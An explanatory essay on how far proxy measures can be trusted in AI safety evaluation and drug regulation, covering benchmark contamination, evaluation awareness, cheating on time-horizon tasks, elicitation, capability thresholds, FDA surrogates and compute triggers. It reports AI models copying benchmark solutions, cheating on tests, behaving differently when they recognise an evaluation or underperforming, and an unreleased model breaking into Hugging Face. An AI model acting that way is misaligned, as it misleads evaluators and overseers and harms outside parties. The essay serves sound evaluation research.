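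OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes may be legitimate, and others may come from tests that are too lenient, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

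### When the system recognises the test

A contaminated model has an unfair advantage on a test even if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Such recognition is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

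A rise of that size could make a model look safer when nothing else about it has changed. Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. The measured rate is:

measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

The measured rate of harmful behaviour is 9.8% at 2% test awareness and 7.9% at 20.6%. The developer would see a fall of almost a fifth and might credit the training. Recognising a test can also distort results in the other direction, if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game and behaves worse than it would in real use.

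Discarding the tests that the model recognised doesn't reliably fix this. The most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and they may also be the most likely to make the model misbehave, in which case the remaining tests would be milder than the original set. Researchers also have to infer recognition from what the model writes or does, so they will miss cases where it recognises a test but shows no sign of it.

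Measurements of awareness have the usual problems of an unvalidated proxy. Ulurmak and Kurban say that claims about awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. The 20.6% figure comes from one training run and one way of counting, so a lower figure from another laboratory wouldn't show that its models are less aware. A rise within a single run, measured the same way throughout, is easier to interpret.

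### One model with three time horizons

A system can also respond to a test by finding a way to pass without doing the task, and the result can depend heavily on how such cases are scored. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

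A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a model solves 40 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated attempts are left out (40 of 70), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The gap grows when researchers convert these rates into a time horizon in hours. If success falls by about 10 percentage points each time tasks double in length, a difference of 30 points equals three doublings, so the horizon is eight times as long when cheating counts as success as when it counts as failure.

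Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated relies on an assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may just have taken an easier route. Leaving them out assumes that the tasks it cheated on were no harder than the rest. Counting them as successes is reasonable only if the target is passing the test by any means, which few people want to measure. The best way to find out what the model can do is to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

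The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. Few test tasks take a person that long, so it is probably an extrapolation. Readers learn more about GPT-5.6 Sol from all three figures and how often it cheated than from any one figure.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy is a held-out measure, which nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. For a benchmark, this usually means new questions that the developer keeps private. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

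Held-out measures also become less accurate as teams use them to choose between models. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions of a model and a private test with a standard error of 1 point. If it releases the version with the highest score, that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. To find out how good that version is, the team needs a second private test with new questions. The second test won't correct a flaw it shares with the first, such as a judge that scores long replies too highly.

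Developers can also revalidate the proxy after each round of optimisation. For a reward model, that means collecting preferences about the chatbot's latest replies and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add this much to the final gold score:

extra gain = β × d × log(k)

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen, although the latter requires eight more rounds of labelling instead of one. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the last, and it cannot hold when the rounds become very short. Retraining also doesn't reduce the regressional part of the problem, because each new reward model still has random errors that optimisation can select for.

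Revalidating a benchmark means repeating the criterion study with current systems. A comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions is evidence about the models compared, and a later model may pass the tests in a different way. Random audits can provide some warning between studies.

The most direct protection is to measure the target separately and keep that measurement out of training. It can use much less data than the proxy, because the developer needs it only at a few checkpoints, but each sample must be large enough to detect a decline. If people label 400 conversations at each checkpoint and about half are satisfactory, only a fall of roughly 7 percentage points or more between two checkpoints would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many labels.

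No such measurement exists for a target like honesty. A developer can still leave one or two proxies out of training and selection, preferably ones that work differently from those it optimises. If the optimised scores keep rising while the others stay flat or fall, the developer has a reason to stop and investigate. However, it can't use the proxies it left out to improve the model, and this will be hardest to accept when they are the best ones it has.

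## Deciding how much weight an unvalidated proxy can carry

Developers and regulators often have to act before anyone has validated the proxy they rely on. A company with a finished model must release it, hold it back or add safeguards, and its main evidence may be a benchmark with no established link to the danger it is meant to measure. The company can still work out how much a result should change its estimate of the danger, and how much that change depends on things it doesn't know.

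Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 20% before any testing. A test flags 90% of the models that have the capability (a sensitivity of 0.9) and clears 60% of those that don't (a specificity of 0.6). Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would flag 180 of them along with 320 of the 800 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 36% chance of being dangerous (180 of 500). The test would clear 20 dangerous models and 480 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 4% chance (20 of 500).

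The fall from 20% to 4% depends on the sensitivity being 0.9. To measure sensitivity, the developer would have to run the test on models already known to have the capability, and there may be few or none. The developer might know only that the sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.9.

| Sensitivity | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 11% |
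| 0.5 | 24% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20% |

After a negative result, the chance that the model is dangerous is then between 4% and 17%. If the sensitivity were as low as 0.4, the test would flag dangerous and harmless models at the same rate, so its results would not change the estimated chance of danger.

Whether the company needs a narrower range depends on what it has to decide. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cost 20 times as much as adding them, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. The company should then add them whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 20, or 5%. A negative result brings the chance below 5% only if the sensitivity is at least about 0.87. If the company thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, it should use their average, 0.7. A negative result then leaves an 11% chance of danger, so the company should add the safeguards.

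To be 95% confident that the test's sensitivity is at least 0.87, the company would need to try it on at least 23 independent dangerous models, even if it flagged every one. Nobody has that many independent models with a capability that is only now appearing.

The starting estimate of 20% matters as much as the test. If experts had said 50%, a negative result would leave a 14% chance of danger even with a sensitivity of 0.9. A company that publishes only the test result leaves out this estimate, which is usually rough and is needed to interpret the result.

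### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A test can have high sensitivity without a validation study if it measures something the danger requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's highest level of concern about cyberattacks, called Critical. A model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human guidance. A model that can't find such flaws is therefore below Critical, but passing a test of finding them doesn't show that a model has reached Critical, because it may still be unable to exploit them.

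This reasoning works only if the model lacks the ability and hasn't just failed to show it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out everything a model can do. If a model has the necessary ability and elicitation brings it out nine times in ten, the sensitivity is 0.9, but if elicitation succeeds only half the time, the sensitivity is 0.5. Much of the uncertainty in the calculation therefore comes from not knowing how hard the testers tried.

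OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, describes a serious attempt to elicit a model's capabilities. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available software for tool use, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better techniques. A model can also underperform when it detects a test, in which case OpenAI proposes either overcoming this or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

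Whether a capability is necessary depends on who is using the model. A model that can't order laboratory materials can't complete a biological attack alone, but an attacker who can order them doesn't need the model's help with that step.

In a safety test, which measures what a model tends to do, one harmful reply proves that the model can give harmful replies, but finding none proves much less. If a model gives no harmful replies to 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval), or 3,000 harmful replies per million similar requests. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so the rate they achieve could be much higher.

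#### The WMDP benchmark

The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark of hazardous knowledge shows how hard it can be to tell whether a test measures a necessary component. Waters's *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* quotes the benchmark's designers as saying that its questions cover information that "correlates with, is neighboring to, or is a component of" hazardous knowledge.

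Questions in the WMDP benchmark relate to hazardous knowledge in three ways. Some cover a component of it, so a model that can't answer them lacks something an attacker would need. Others cover neighbouring knowledge, and a model could fail these and still know the dangerous part. The rest only correlate with hazardous knowledge and may measure general ability, which WMDP scores closely follow. The overall score combines all three kinds, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if every question covered a component.

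WMDP has a good reason to accept a gap between its questions and its target. A public exam made up entirely of hazardous knowledge would be a study guide for attackers, so moving the questions closer to the target would make the benchmark itself more dangerous.

A low score may also reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A high score shows that the model can answer questions about the material, but not that it would help someone use the material in a laboratory. In the trial with novices, chatbots chosen for their high scores on other biology tests did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. A developer can reasonably use WMDP to decide which models need closer study, but should be reluctant to clear a model on a low score alone.

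### How the FDA uses unproven surrogates

Drug regulators have more experience of acting on unproven proxies than AI companies do. The FDA divides surrogate endpoints into three categories:

| Category | Evidence that the surrogate predicts patient benefit | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still studying the link | Research and early trials, but not approval |
| Reasonably likely | Strong reasons from biology or population studies, but too few clinical data | Accelerated approval |
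| Validated | A clear mechanism, and strong clinical data that effects on the surrogate predict effects on patients | Traditional approval |

Bone density is a validated surrogate in trials of osteoporosis drugs. Under the FDA's draft guidance on myeloma, residual disease could support accelerated approval. A marker's category depends on how it is used, so a marker can be a validated surrogate in one disease and only a candidate in another.

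Accelerated approval began in 1992, when AIDS patients were dying while drugs went through long trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Confirmation matters because a drug can improve a well-supported marker without helping patients, as in the Lp(a)HORIZON trial, where a drug lowered the marker but didn't prevent heart attacks.

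Supporters of accelerated approval point out that patients with a fatal disease may not live to see the results of a longer trial. Critics reply that companies have little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial once they are selling the drug. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

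This argument depends heavily on delay, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose half of the drugs approved early work, giving patients 1 unit of benefit a year, while the other half do 0.5 units of harm a year. A full trial before approval would have taken four years, so early approval gains an average of 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2 units per drug. If the FDA removes the failures after four years, the average harm is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1, and patients are better off. If it takes 12 years, as it did with Makena, the harm is 3 and patients are worse off. The gain from early access stops growing when the full trial would have ended, but the harm from a failed drug continues until someone withdraws it.

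A 2022 law let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval and made it quicker to withdraw approval. These changes address the delay, but they don't make the surrogate more likely to predict clinical benefit.

#### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The hardest recent case involved amyloid, a protein that forms clumps called plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen's drug aducanumab removes these plaques. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After analyzing more data, the company reported that the high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial but brought no benefit in the other.

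In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against treating the positive trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency used the accelerated route, treating the removal of amyloid as reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

Supporters said that patients had no other treatment aimed at the disease itself and that those willing to accept the risks shouldn't have to wait. Critics thought the decision misused the surrogate. Accelerated approval is for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has measured yet, but Biogen had already measured aducanumab's effect twice, with conflicting results. Earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients. The FDA gave Biogen until about 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. In 2024, Biogen dropped the drug and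 ended the trial before it could show whether aducanumab works, saying it wanted to use its resources elsewhere.

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, was confirmed much faster. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed amyloid, and traditional approval in July. The trial behind the traditional approval followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66, a 27% slower decline. Brain scans showed swelling or fluid in 12.6% of the lecanemab group and 1.7% of the placebo group, often without symptoms.

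Critics of lecanemab doubt that patients or families would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Supporters reply that the benefit of slower decline could grow over several years, though an 18-month trial can't show that it does.

Even after lecanemab's success, it is unclear whether removing amyloid predicts a benefit from other drugs. Gantenerumab removed a similar amount of amyloid in two trials that ended in 2022. Its estimated benefits were 0.31 and 0.19 points, neither statistically significant. Both 95% intervals include lecanemab's 0.45, so all three trials are compatible with a small benefit from removing amyloid. This gives the surrogate some support, but the evidence came after the FDA had approved aducanumab, so it can't justify that decision.

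### What trial reports should disclose

Doctors who read about a trial may not realise that its main result is about a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 items that reports of these trials should include. The checklist extends CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials.

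- **Abstract and introduction (two items):** in each, state that the main outcome is a surrogate and name the target outcome it replaces.
- **Methods (three items):** give the reason for using a surrogate. Describe the evidence that it is valid, or the lack of evidence, including whether that evidence covers this intervention, disease and population. Say whether the researchers chose the sample size to show an effect on the surrogate large enough to predict a benefit.
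- **Results (one item):** if the surrogate is part of a combined outcome, report the effect on every part.
- **Discussion (three items):** interpret the result in light of the surrogate's validity and the likely balance of benefits and risks. Comment on whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms. State any plans to check the result against the target outcome.
- **Other information (two items):** say whether and how researchers told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would use a surrogate. If the trial collected data on both the surrogate and the target, explain how other researchers can get them.

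The item on evidence of validity is the most useful because it requires researchers to report when there is none. One example from Manyara and colleagues is a trial whose main outcome was a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone. Its researchers wrote that no published data specifically showed a clinical benefit from such a fall, and they cited only observational studies. Readers can therefore see that the support for this outcome is weak.

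The evidence for a proxy has to match the intervention being tested. A meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants linked larger falls in blood pressure to fewer cardiovascular events. A trial of renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves near the kidneys, relied on this evidence, although the 123 trials had tested drugs. Manyara and colleagues rewrote the trial's justification to say that more evidence was needed for the procedure.

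In an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 that used a surrogate as their main outcome discussed its validity. Reporting may have improved since then, but Manyara and colleagues could not find a trial report that described well how participants were told about the surrogate, so they had to adapt an example from a published protocol.

The checklist doesn't require anyone to change a trial's design or prove that a surrogate works. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) also published a companion checklist for trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. In it, they urge researchers to consider collecting data on the target outcome even when the trial is too small to give a clear answer. Combined with data from other trials, these results could later help validate the surrogate or reveal harms.

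AI companies could include much of this list in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. A card might name the danger each benchmark stands in for, describe any evidence linking the two, and state when there is none.

### How AI companies set thresholds

#### OpenAI's two kinds of test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical capability levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical level.

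OpenAI can't test directly whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so it starts with automated tests of proxies, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level. It gathers further evidence through deep dives, which can be expert attacks on the model, outside evaluations or laboratory studies.

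OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the automated results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a level or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. Company leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

This arrangement could mislead the company about how well its automated tests work. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6. They would flag 10 dangerous models and 32 harmless ones. If OpenAI ran deep dives only on those 42, it would miss the other 10 dangerous models and find that the tests had flagged every dangerous model it knew about. Diagnostic researchers face the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a full examination.

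OpenAI promises periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, which could reveal dangerous models the tests missed. However, the main text of the framework doesn't specify how often a deep dive should follow a negative result. Doing deep dives on a random sample of cleared models would let OpenAI estimate how many dangerous ones the tests miss, much as random A/B tests do for product changes.

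In August 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused work that did not meet stricter controls. After more testing, it concluded in September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused the work before it was sure, which follows from the calculation when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

In July, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% extra computing. That is a lot, but the monitoring protects the company even when it misjudges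 a model's capabilities.

#### Anthropic's comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic made its CB-2 decision about Opus 5.5 by comparing it with another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already ruled out of CB-2 because of its weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

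This argument is that the model lacks something necessary, so it could be strong evidence. It holds only if the failures would persist under better elicitation, a team developing a new weapon couldn't work around them, and Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1. A model that improved on only some of the weaknesses might be more useful to such a team than the summary suggests.

A company that compares each new model only with its immediate predecessor can miss a large cumulative improvement. If each model is 5% better than the last, every difference will look modest, yet the tenth model will be 63% better than the starting point. Anthropic reduces this risk by referring to specific weaknesses as well as overall performance. A fixed standard, such as a list of tasks a CB-2 model would have to complete, would reduce it further.

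MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questions the evidence behind that determination. The reviewers encourage Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with people, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as they knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, several months and several models earlier. Their requests are reasonable, especially because the later decision about Opus 5.5 relies on the one about Mythos 5.1, though an old test isn't necessarily a bad one.

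Anthropic also updated its threshold for the development of new biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Revising a definition can improve it, but "below CB-2" may then refer to different standards in two system cards.

The CB-1 decision needs much less evidence. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as dangerous enough to need expanded biological safeguards and accepts that these may block some legitimate biology questions. If the model turns out to give attackers little practical help, some researchers will have had questions refused needlessly. That is a much smaller mistake than releasing a CB-2 model under safeguards designed for CB-1.

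Outside testing covered AI research but not biology. METR (2026) used five tasks and 10 business days of access to assess whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR notes that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

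EU regulators use a much cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. Under the AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

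California's law for the most advanced models also uses training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company aims to comply with both laws.

The main argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when no benchmark can be run. It is also hard to manipulate, because a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming, as it could with its score on a hacking test. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The same rule also applies to every developer.

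The main argument against a training-compute limit is that the link between compute and capability keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4.4 × 10²³, well below the limit. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output, or let a model spend longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. A specialised biology model may be dangerous with far less compute than a general chatbot.

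The limit will also cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Raising it would exclude them but let through more of the efficient ones, so no single limit can solve both problems for long.

These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but they are weaker objections to using it as a trigger for testing. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, so the Commission needs its power to designate smaller models, and it has to look for dangerous ones. It can also change the threshold as technology improves.

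### What has to happen after the decision

The arrangements differ most in what they require once someone has acted on the proxy:

| Arrangement | Provisional decision | What should follow | Who decides whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA accelerated approval | The company can sell the drug | A trial of the drug's effect on patients | The FDA |
| OpenAI's framework | The model is above or below a level | Safeguards if above, and reassessment if new evidence emerges | OpenAI |
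| Anthropic's thresholds | The model is treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Safeguards for CB-1, and new evaluations of later models | Anthropic |
| EU compute limit | The developer has extra duties | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission |

Only accelerated approval requires someone to measure the target. For biological weapons, that would mean waiting and counting attacks, which no regulator would accept. AI companies can improve their proxies, for example by running laboratory studies with people, and add safeguards that work even if the proxy is wrong. But collecting more proxies with the same weakness may make a company more confident in its estimates without improving them.

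The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic define their own thresholds and their own leaders decide whether their models have crossed them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges, which is sensible, but it sets no date by which anyone must look for that evidence. The amyloid case shows that even a legal requirement to gather evidence can go unmet if the deadline is nine years away and the company drops the product first.

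OpenAI has since added checks before some decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It also describes how OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Deciding in stages limits the damage from a wrong estimate because each stage expands the model's access only a little.

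Checks after release matter too, because a model's behaviour can change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, which the organisation now runs repeatedly on models from ten developers. Over about a month, most results stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A refusal score from launch day can soon be out of date. Repeating the test shows whether the score has changed, but not whether it measured danger in the first place.

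How much evidence to require also depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. The FDA can withdraw a drug, and a company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a developer should require stronger evidence before publishing them. Under its framework, OpenAI would treat releasing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment.

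AI developers could adopt the deadline used in accelerated approval, even though they can't run the outcome trial. A decision that a model is below CB-2 could expire after six months, or sooner if someone finds a much better way to elicit its abilities. The developer would say in advance which results would reverse the decision, such as the model completing a particular research task it had previously failed. When the decision expired, the developer would have to retest the model with the best methods then available, or apply the stronger safeguards until it did.
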